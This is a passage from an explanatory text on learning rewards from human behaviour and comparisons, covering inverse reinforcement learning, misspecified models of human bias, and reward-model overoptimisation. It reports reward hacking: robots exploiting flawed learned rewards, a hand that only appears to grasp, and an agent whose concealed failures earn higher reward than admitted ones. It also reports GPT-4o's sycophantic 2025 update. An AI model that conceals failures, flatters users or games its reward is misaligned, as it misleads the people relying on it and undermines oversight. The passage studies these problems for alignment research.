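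Swamy and colleagues reproduced this difference in a controlled test on summarising texts. They used DPO to train one language model directly on comparisons between summaries. For another, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, had it rank 25 new summaries of each text, and used DPO to train the language model on the best and worst of these. GPT-4o, the judge, preferred summaries from the models trained using the reward model. The extra step even improved a model already trained directly on the comparisons, without any new human data.

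They explain this by arguing that behaviour is easier to judge than to produce. Judging a path through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires finding the right turn at every junction. The standard for judging behaviour therefore takes fewer examples to learn than the behaviour itself, and reinforcement learning can then use that standard to work out the behaviour. If so, the reward model helps by making better use of limited data, and its advantage should disappear once there are enough comparisons to determine the behaviour directly.

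Several findings fit this account. A reward model much smaller than the language model chose among summaries about as well as one of equal size, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. Nearly tripling the number of texts used in the extra step hardly helped, which counts against more practice as the explanation for the gain. Swamy and colleagues also predicted that the gain would vanish where judging a summary is no easier than writing one. With two-word summaries, it shrank to about one percentage point at most. It vanished when they scored summaries by ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words appear in the same order in a reference summary, because anyone who knows the reference well enough to judge could copy it.

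Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenge part of this explanation in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They prove that a language model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to produce them. The difficulty of producing good answers therefore doesn't explain why scores based on a language model's own probabilities usually rank answers less accurately than a separate reward model does. In one experiment, they trained a language model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. It distinguished correct cycles from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than a separate reward model at 98.0%, but couldn't produce a single correct cycle.

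They argue that the usual difference in accuracy arises because scores based on a model's own probabilities depend more on the exact words of an answer, and so transfer badly to paraphrases. This might also explain Swamy and colleagues' two exceptions. Two-word summaries leave little room for paraphrase, and ROUGE-L rewards exact wording, so sensitivity to wording would do less harm in both cases. Judging an answer may still be easier than producing one, but these experiments don't establish that this is why separate reward models help.

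More recent work supports the narrower claim that a model can improve by training on judgements when the judge is good enough. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a model with 1.7 billion parameters gained nothing from a judge of its own size trained on its own answers, but did gain from a judge with 32 billion. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), where models learn from pairwise judgements, the trained model beat its untrained version in 54.6% of comparisons at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion. However, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) finds that judges that reason before they answer are more accurate than simpler judges on a fixed test, but are often worse when a model trains on their verdicts.

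### How much of the true reward improvement needs

Software that maximises a learned reward chooses the parking policy from among the courier's policies whenever the learned weight on parking is above 0.54. The weight could be 0.6 or 0.95 instead of her true 0.8, and she would still go from 5.4 to 7.4. At 0.5 the software chooses the quiet policy, which is worth only 4 to her, although both learned weights have the right sign. Syed and Schapire's cautious mixture needed only the correct signs, but full maximisation also needs the trade-off to be roughly right.

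Fitting her behaviour doesn't provide this. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matched her totals exactly, but maximising its final weights gives the quiet policy. So surpassing people does require more than reproducing their behaviour. The learned reward has to be right about which changes to her current behaviour are improvements, but the employer doesn't need her views on population ethics, or even her exact weight on parking.

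A learned reward doesn't have to be right every time to outdo its demonstrators. In the simulations of *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a judge whose scores correlated at 0.5 with true quality picked the candidate it scored highest out of 4,096, and achieved about half the gain of a perfect judge. This result requires the judge's errors to be no worse among the top candidates than elsewhere, but under heavy optimisation they often are.

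What counts as improvement can also change as the policy gets better. T-REX's learned reward for Pong favoured long games without a clear winner. All the demonstrations were defeats, and for a player who loses badly, lasting longer is an improvement. The policy improved from −6 to −2, close to a draw. Beyond that point, a better player wins quickly, so the same reward would discourage winning.

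## What a wrong model of the person costs

Alice has nine days to write a paper. Each day she can work, for a reward of −1, or wait, for a reward of 0. If she works, she later receives a positive reward for the paper. That reward shrinks very slightly with each day she delays, and she can't get it after the ninth day. She waits eight days and works on the ninth. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans simulated this case to see what a learner would conclude about how much the paper matters to her.

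Someone without biases would do the work on the first day if the paper was worth more than the effort, and otherwise never. A learner that assumes optimal choice, apart from random noise of unknown size, so treats each day of waiting as evidence that Alice doesn't care about the paper. After six days, it assigned a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort. When she finally did the work, the learner attributed all her behavior to noise, and its estimate returned roughly to its starting point.

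A second learner also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, under which a reward *d* days away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value. People who discount like this put off things they care about. Suppose *k* = 1, the effort of working is worth −1, the finished paper is worth 6, and the reward arrives three days after the work. Working today is worth −1 + 6/4 = 0.5 to Alice, and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 6/5 = 0.7, so she decides to start tomorrow. The next day she makes the same calculation and puts the work off again. On the last day she can't postpone it any further, and she works because 0.5 is better than nothing. The second learner never became confident that she didn't care about the paper. An assistant that relied on the first learner might have cleared the paper from her calendar on day six.

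Accounting for a person's bias when learning their reward helps only if the assumed bias is roughly the right one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that wrongly attributes this to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant might then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

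### Which errors the standard models tolerate

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* identifies which errors are harmless when data are unlimited. The learner assumes one link between reward and behaviour, but the person follows another. The learner then picks a reward that would produce the observed behaviour if its assumption were true. The table shows which errors still lead to a reward that ranks all policies correctly, or at least ranks the right ones highest.

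| Assumed model | Ranking of all policies is right if | Best policies are right if |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Only the noise level β is wrong | The person takes the best action most often in every situation |
| The economists' version | Only the noise level is wrong | No simple condition is known |
| Always optimal | Never guaranteed, even without errors | There is no error at all |

If a single β holds in all situations, getting it wrong is harmless because the error only rescales the reward. But if the person chooses carefully in the morning and carelessly at night, the rescaling differs between the two, and the learner may get the trade-offs between them wrong. Pooling people causes the same problem, as in the example by Kim and colleagues where nine careless couriers outweighed a careful one.

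The condition for finding the best policy is much looser. Suppose three streets are worth 3, 2 and 1 to the courier, and she takes them on 50%, 20% and 30% of mornings, because the third is more familiar than the second. With β = 1, the learner scores the first street 0.92 above the second and 0.51 above the third. It correctly ranks the first street best but wrongly ranks the third above the second. When the first street is closed, it will therefore choose a street worth 1 to her instead of one worth 2.

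Erratic people often meet this condition, but people with a steady bias may not. Alice waits on eight days when working would be better for her, and a courier who takes a slow street out of habit nine times in ten usually makes the worse choice. The optimality model fails even for erratic people, because it treats every observed action as a best action.

All three models also fail if the learner is wrong about how fast the person discounts the future, or about the dynamics on which she bases her choices. Published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely, so an error here is almost certain. The 2022 paper required the learned and true rankings to match exactly, and suggested that a nearly correct discount rate would give a similar ranking. Skalse and Abate (2024) checked this using STARC distances in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*,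 and found that there is no such guarantee. However small the error in the discount rate or the dynamics, the learned reward can be 0.5 or more away from the true one, about the distance between two unrelated rewards.

This happens because potential shaping adds rewards that cancel out at only one discount factor. If the courier's discount factor is 0.9 and the software assumes 0.91, a learned reward can fit her log perfectly and still contain a false bonus of any size for reaching the bridge.

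Software that plans with the same wrong discount rate in the same streets still finds the actions she takes most often, because the extra rewards cancel in its calculations too. The error matters when somebody corrects the rate or treats the reward as a description of what she values. When a person cares about only a single event, such as reaching one destination, the discount rate doesn't affect which policies are best, so a learner that considers only rewards of this kind can have the rate wrong without harm.

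### Opposite rewards, similar behaviour

Skalse and Abate prove that a model which predicts nearly the right behaviour is guaranteed to yield nearly the right reward only if very different rewards always lead to clearly different behaviour. No model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward meets that condition, so neither the Boltzmann model nor the economists' version does.

Suppose two streets are worth 0.01 and −0.01 to the courier. With β = 1, she takes the better one 50.5% of the time. If her preference were reversed, she would take that same street 49.5% of the time, so an error of one percentage point in the predicted frequency is enough to reverse the inferred reward. Sampling error can also reverse it, and an analyst would need about 40,000 recorded choices to be reasonably sure which street she prefers.

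Few people have preferences this faint, and Skalse and Abate agree that the example alone isn't very worrying. But their theorem also covers sets of rewards that are all of ordinary size, because shaping can make a reward large without affecting behaviour. Two rewards can have the same large values at the bridge and differ only in which street is rewarded slightly more.

The size of the loss depends on how one measures it. The courier loses only 0.02 by taking the wrong street. Under STARC distances, this is still a complete failure, because they compare rewards by how they rank policies and ignore how much is at stake. That standard is right if the reward may later guide choices where the same preference applies thousands of times, but it is too strict for planning tomorrow's round.

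### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe the reward by a list θ of numbers, such as the value of reaching a goal, and measure how far the inferred list is from the true one. They measure the error in the behavioural model as the KL divergence between the person's real choices and those the model predicts.

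Their first theorem shows that when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can make the squared error in θ more than half the largest possible. This can happen with any set of recorded actions. The person for whom it happens is very contrived, though, because she is far more likely than the model predicts to take exactly the recorded actions, but not actions right next to them.

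The second theorem excludes such people by requiring both the person's behaviour and the model to be strongly log-concave in θ. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes her switch to vanilla. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big],$$

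where θ̃ is the inferred list, θ\* the true one, π\* the person's policy, π̃ the model's prediction and *c* a measure of how strongly the condition holds. If *c* = 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.01, the squared error is at most 0.04 on average, so θ is typically off by no more than about 0.2. Halving that figure requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

This result differs from Skalse and Abate's because it rests on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, which rules out shaping and therefore the false bonus at the bridge. They also measure distance between lists of numbers, so 0.01 and −0.01 count as close even though they lead to opposite streets. Skalse and Abate criticise both choices, and call log-concavity an opaque condition that Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation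 problem that violates it. Still, their assumptions suit cases where the analyst already knows the reward's form and only has to estimate a few numbers.

The guarantee can also be too loose to be useful. If a person discounts at 0.9 but the model assumes 0.95, with five possible actions and rewards of at most 1, the formula guarantees only that the divergence is at most 100. Even at a divergence of 5, the model would typically underestimate the probability of the person's choices by a factor of about 150.

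Their experiments are therefore better evidence than the bound. In three small grids, a simulated person could walk to a distant goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer spot worth 1, with lava along the way and a 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, and others discounted the future too heavily. The error in the inferred value grew at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. The same pattern held in the computer game Lunar Lander, where the unknown was the position of the landing pad.

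Ten real people then played Lunar Lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a clone on the players' combined data and gradually shifted the learner's model of the players from near-perfect play towards the clone. The learner's estimate of the landing pad's position kept improving as the model changed. This is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number, and its model was improved using a clone of the players themselves. Researchers who improve a model using psychological theory have no such clone to guide them.

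### Biases that reveal more

A person's bias can even help a learner infer their reward, if the learner knows the bias. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated biased people, each by changing one part of the usual calculation of a best policy. Some looked only a few steps ahead, some expected good luck, and some overestimated their control over chance. In 20 random environments, a learner that knew each person's bias exactly watched up to 30 actions and assigned probabilities to 64 possible rewards. For every type of bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses, the learner inferred the reward better at some strength of the bias than it did from a perfectly rational person. Moderate optimism improved inference the most.

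Rational people may act the same way whatever they want, so watching them can reveal little about their preferences. Chan and colleagues tested this with a simulated driver who had one of four possible rewards, which differed in how much speed mattered. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four rewards. One who planned only three or five steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if speed mattered enough. After watching the driver who planned seven steps ahead, the learner typically gave the true reward a probability of 25%, no better than chance. After watching the one who planned three steps ahead, it gave the true reward a probability of about 50%.

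This advantage depends on knowing the bias. When the learner treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. In one grid, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she can't see the large one further off. A learner that assumes she can see both infers that the small one is worth nearly as much.

In many cases, though, a model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength was good enough. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a limited planning horizon and heavy discounting, did less harm than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Chan and colleagues add that learning more from a biased person than from a rational one still requires a precise model. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that their behaviour reveals more, but they tested only simulated people.

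### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so one option is to have a neural network learn how a person plans. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that this requires further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and tried two additional assumptions. In one version, the learner was given the rewards for some tasks and used those tasks to learn how the person planned. In the other, it was given no rewards, but started from a model of near-optimal planning and adjusted it to fit the person's behavior.

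They tested 12 kinds of simulated people on random 14-by-14 grids, with 8,000 demonstrations from each kind. The table shows how much true reward software obtained when it planned with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. All four methods used the same kind of neural network.

| Simulated person | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Learn from tasks with known rewards | Learn from a near-optimal start |
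|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |
| Hyperbolic discounter | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Hyperbolic discounter, noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |

Learning the biases beat both fixed assumptions on average. But a neural network only approximates planning, and this lowered scores more than learning the biases raised them. When the person was optimal, an exact planning calculation scored 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. The exact calculation also did better with all five kinds of biased but noise-free people, scoring 87.5% to 98.9% against the network's 81.0% to 91.8%, even though it wrongly assumed that they had no bias. But with noisy people, its score fell as low as 8.7%.

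In these grids, ignoring noise did far more damage than ignoring bias. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because someone who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, however strange her route, and going there and staying is nearly the whole task. Biases should matter more when the goal isn't a place we can see someone reach. The network's weakness is the part of this 2019 result most likely to be out of date now, as Shah and colleagues expected.

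Without the near-optimal start, the inferred rewards obtained only 2.6% of the maximum, about as much as knowing nothing. Yet this version predicted behaviour better than the others. In new grids, it predicted 72.4% of an optimal person's moves, compared with 63.6% with the near-optimal start. It had found a combination of planner and reward that fitted the behaviour very well, but the reward was useless for deciding what to do.

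### Options the person never considered

A learner can also be wrong about what a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that thinks she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

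Freedman and colleagues simulated people crossing grids that contained lava and a goal. Each person chose the best route they had thought of. A robot then inferred the reward from that route, using a wrong list of the routes the person had considered. The table gives the average loss compared with a robot that had the right list, so a negative number means the error helped.

| Routes the robot assumed | Person had thought of the best route | Person had not |
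|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's | 0.04 | – |
| All of the person's, and more | −0.04 | 0.228 |
| Some of the person's, and others | −0.001 | 2.059 |

The first two errors in the left-hand column are mirror images, so their effects cancel on average. In every group, the typical loss was zero because the robot's best route usually didn't change. The high average in the bottom right corner comes from a few very large losses, up to 24.7.

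These happen when the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's list. Suppose the courier knows two slow roads and takes the slightly better one. The software's list leaves out the worse road but includes three fast roads she doesn't know about. Her choice is the slowest road on the list, so the software infers that she likes driving slowly. If the list had also included the worse road, her avoiding it would have been some evidence that she dislikes delay. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest making the list too long rather than too short. If the person picks something that isn't on the list, the robot can at least detect that its assumptions are wrong and fall back on a safe policy.

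A long list doesn't remove the problem, as the peanut example shows. In another test, people considered only routes that ended at the goal, as the word "goal" suggests. The robot also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and that extra route led to a loss of 0.666.

### Showing and teaching

People also behave differently when they know that a machine is learning from them. Suppose a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who just wants to get somewhere will use either, while a person who wants to teach the robot will walk on the grass to show that it is allowed. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call the first person literal and the second pedagogic, and ask which one a robot should assume it is watching.

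Suppose the robot starts at even odds that the grass is allowed, then sees the person on the pavement. If it assumes a literal person, it puts the chance that the grass is allowed at one in three. If it assumes a teacher, it is certain that the grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. The robot is wrong to be certain if the person was only walking to work.

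Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general. Let *U*(human, robot) be how well the pair does, with L for literal and P for pedagogic. Then

$$U(P,P)\;\ge\;U(P,L)\;\ge\;U(L,L)\;\ge\;U(L,P).$$

Each robot is the best possible response to the kind of person it assumes, so no other robot does better with that person. With a literal person, then, a robot that reads people literally does at least as well as one that reads them as teachers. The literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal person, because teaching, by definition, helps it at least as much as literal behaviour does. A robot that reads a teacher literally therefore never does worse than one that reads a literal person as a teacher.

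Milli and Dragan checked this with data from 60 people who crossed a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost them points. One group earned points only for their own moves, while the other also earned the points of a learner who would study their route. As the proof predicts, a robot that assumed people were teaching did significantly worse with literal people than a robot that assumed people were literal did with teachers. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the other robot with people who were trying to teach, though not significantly. This went against the theory, even though psychologists had already fitted the model of teaching to these people's behaviour.

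The likely explanation is that people vary in how much they teach. Milli and Dragan estimated this for each person, but doing so made no difference. They also found that a model that predicts people better can lead to worse inferences about what those people want, as in Shah and colleagues' test.

### When the data are comparisons

Comparisons avoid some of these problems. As Freedman and colleagues note, the options are the two items shown, so the learner does not have to infer what the person was choosing between. Its model of what she saw of each item and how she judged it can still be wrong.

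Suppose a software agent tries to install a program and then writes a summary, and the rater reads only the summary. A real success is worth 2 to her, a failure that the agent admits is worth −1, and a failure it conceals is worth −3, because she will rely on a program that isn't there. She knows that nine in ten reports of success are true, so the expected value of such a report to her is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−3) = 1.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she therefore prefers a concealed failure to an admitted one 92% of the time. A reward model trained on the assumption that she saw everything will score concealing a failure 2.5 points above admitting it, when the correct score is 2 points below. With more comparisons of the same kind, the estimated gap will settle closer to 2.5 points, so the error will remain.

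A learner that accounts for what the rater saw can do better. If it also has comparisons in which she could check that the program worked, it can infer that a real success is worth 2. Solving 0.9 × 2 + 0.1*y* = 1.5 then gives a value of −3 for a concealed failure. But this depends on an accurate model of what she believed. If the learner assumes she trusted only eight reports in ten instead of nine, it gets −0.5 for a concealed failure and again ranks concealment above honesty.

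Raters may also judge by something other than the total reward. Chan and colleagues mention evidence that people sometimes remember an experience by its most intense moment and neglect how long it lasted. Suppose one clip contains moments worth 5, −2 and −2, and another contains three moments worth 2 each. The second has the higher total, 6 to 1. A rater who goes by the best moment prefers the first clip 95% of the time. A reward model that adds up moments can fit this preference only by getting their values wrong, for example by giving the bad moments positive values.

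Other ways of judging clips do less harm. Suppose one clip shows the courier a minute from her customer, driving the wrong way for three minutes, and another shows her far away, driving the right way for three minutes. At −1 a minute, both total −3, so a model based on totals predicts an even split. A rater who judges the quality of each decision gives the first clip a penalty of 6, for three minutes wasted and three more to drive back, and the second no penalty. The rater prefers the second clip 99.8% of the time. A learner using the model based on totals will then infer something like the true reward with averaged potential shaping, where Φ(*s*) is the best total the courier can still achieve from situation *s*. That reward ranks all policies correctly in the streets where people rated the clips, but it may not transfer to other streets.

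*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* reports a 2025 study in which human raters' beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected which behaviour they preferred. For instance, a rater who trusts a robot's balance may prefer that it take a short path along a ledge, while one who expects it to fall prefers the long way round. Both want the robot to arrive quickly and undamaged. A reward model that ignores their beliefs will represent the disagreement as a difference in values.

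## How far a learned reward can be optimised

Raters who trust a robot too much can introduce a small error into a reward model. The harm this does depends on how hard training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates. Finding the point where the true reward begins to fall takes many human judgements, because people must judge new outputs at every stage of training.

### A gold model in place of people

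Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by treating the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the results. Finally, they optimised GPT-3 language models against the smaller reward models while tracking the gold score.

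They optimised the learned reward with reinforcement learning, which changes the language model, and with best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers to each prompt from the unchanged model and returns the one with the highest learned reward. The KL divergence of best-of-*n* sampling from the starting model is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves describe how much gold reward the two methods gain:

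$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

In both formulas, α measures how much the learned reward helps and β how quickly its errors offset that help as optimisation increases. Their values differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-*n*, the gain peaks at 1 when *d* = 2, a divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers. It falls back to zero at a divergence of 16, which would take about 24 million answers. In the reinforcement learning formula, the gain falls to zero at 7.4 times the divergence at which it peaks.

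Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller one's.

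Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* to achieve a similar improvement, so a KL budget that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

Random errors alone don't necessarily make the gold reward fall. Suppose the learned reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. When the learned reward increases, the gold reward then increases by half as much on average, so it rises more slowly but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher rewards well past the point where extra length helps.

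### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to higher gold scores, but no clean formula for how much higher. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K*, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

Their explanation treats optimisation as picking a winner from a crowd. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of *n* answers is about σ√(2 log *n*) above the average when *n* is large. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers and provide no information about any others. Only some of those answers are relevant to a new prompt, say a fraction *p*. Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy can then gain more than

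$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

They also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of this limit, even if the labels are noisy.

To test the formula, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 answers and selected among them with the learned reward. They then recorded the highest average gold score this selection achieved.

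√log *M* explained 97% to 99% of the variation in this peak with noise-free labels, and about 95% to 96% when added noise reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model without noise, √log *M* explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% and 57.1% for formulas based on √*M* and *M*. But plain log *M* did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better with noisy labels. Each fit used only ten trained models, so the evidence that returns diminish sharply is much stronger than the evidence for √log *M* specifically.

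Returns diminish sharply. If gains were exactly proportional to √log *M*, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gains by only 40%. Doubling the gain achieved with 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion comparisons.

Based on this formula, Aouad and colleagues advise increasing the KL budget *K* in step with log(*pM*), because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Suppose a developer has 300,000 comparisons and 1% of the answers in them are relevant to a typical prompt. Then log(*pM*) is about 8, which is the KL divergence from choosing the best of roughly 8,000 answers. With twice as many comparisons, the developer could choose among twice as many answers. Nobody knows *p* precisely, so the advice is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works than for setting one from scratch. It is also untested for reinforcement learning,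 because the experiments only selected or reweighted answers from an unchanged language model.

In both studies, the gold model stands in for people. Gao and colleagues point out that people may choose options that only appear to match what they want, and that their set-up can't capture the resulting overoptimisation. Their example is a robot hand in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. Because the gold and learned reward models are both language models, they may also make similar mistakes, so a learned model may predict the gold score better than it would predict people's considered judgements. The 2022 language models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for models that are.

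### Why accuracy is a poor guide

Developers usually test a reward model by the share of new comparisons it predicts correctly. This measure weights all mistakes equally, although some are harmless and others ruin the result. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a learned reward that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the answers are in the right order, so the highest-scoring answer is still the best one.

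Suppose a learned reward ranks answers correctly, with true quality rising evenly from 0 to 0.99, except that the top-scoring 1% are worthless. It still ranks 98% of random pairs correctly. Best-of-10 sampling raises average quality from 0.49 to 0.81. With 100 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one is worthless, in which case best-of-100 sampling picks a worthless one. Average quality drops to 0.36, worse than picking an answer at random. Making the error ten times rarer would raise the best number of answers to sample only from about 10 to about 31.

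*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item. The paper proves that, for best-of-*n* and several related methods, the average true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation increases, so it can rise, fall, rise then fall, or fall then rise. The table illustrates these four shapes with the example above and three variations on it, using average quality calculated for best-of-*n* sampling.

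| How true quality varies with the learned reward | 1 answer | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Rises, but the top 1% are worthless | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Falls, but the top 1% are perfect | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Falls throughout | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Under the theorem's conditions, once true quality has risen and then fallen, it won't recover. An early fall is harder to interpret because it could match either of the last two rows. The theorem assumes that stronger optimisation always shifts probability towards higher-scoring answers in a regular way, which real training may not do.

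Rewards learned from comparisons can contain errors like the worthless 1%. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each. They generated the comparisons from a known true reward, so they could check the results against it.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
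|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In nearly all the feeding demonstrations, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour movement towards the back of the head, which in the data was equivalent to closeness to the mouth. The trained robot therefore moved the spoon past the person's face and behind the head. In the reaching task, good attempts happened to be slightly faster, so the reward model gave a small bonus for speed. The robot folded its arm and spun it very fast, earning far more from this bonus than it could have by reaching the target.

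In these cases, reinforcement learning did find behaviour that the learned reward favoured. The reward scored the bad feeding behaviour at 277 and the successful behaviour at 124. Tien and colleagues found that removing irrelevant measurements, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot. This didn't help with feeding, where the misleading measurement was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needed. Removing information about the food from the feeding reward model's inputs cut success from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping any food on it.

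Higher accuracy on held-out comparisons didn't reliably lead to better behaviour. With noise added to the preferences, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A reward model can also rank every answer correctly and still train a language model slowly. Suppose the language model usually writes one of two answers and almost never writes a third, much better one. A reward model that scores them 0, 0.01 and 1 ranks them correctly, but the gap between the first two scores is so small that training shifts the language model towards the second answer very slowly. If that gap were ten times as large, training would initially raise the true reward about ten times as fast.

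Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with reward variance, or how widely the scores spread over the answers a language model is likely to give. They prove that low variance makes training slow, however accurate the reward model is. They then trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several reward models, again with another model's score as the true reward. Each reward model learned from the language model's own answers, answers in a standard dataset, or a mixture of the two. The last two rows of the table show the true reward itself and a version that ranks answers identically but has scores closer together.

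| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the language model's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the language model's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. Early in training, a learned reward worked better than the true reward. With longer training on a learned reward, however, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Across the rewards tested, variance predicted the improvement after one pass through the training prompts (a correlation of 0.83), but accuracy alone did not. An average of variance and accuracy predicted it best (0.94), though this result comes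 from only six reward models.

The best reward model therefore depends on the method and the length of training. With best-of-*n* sampling, only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always best. In a short training run, a wide spread of scores may matter more than a few extra points of accuracy. Razin and colleagues also show that a reward model that works well for one language model can train another slowly, because the second produces different answers. This is a problem for public rankings that give each reward model a single accuracy score.

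### Approval from real people

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later.

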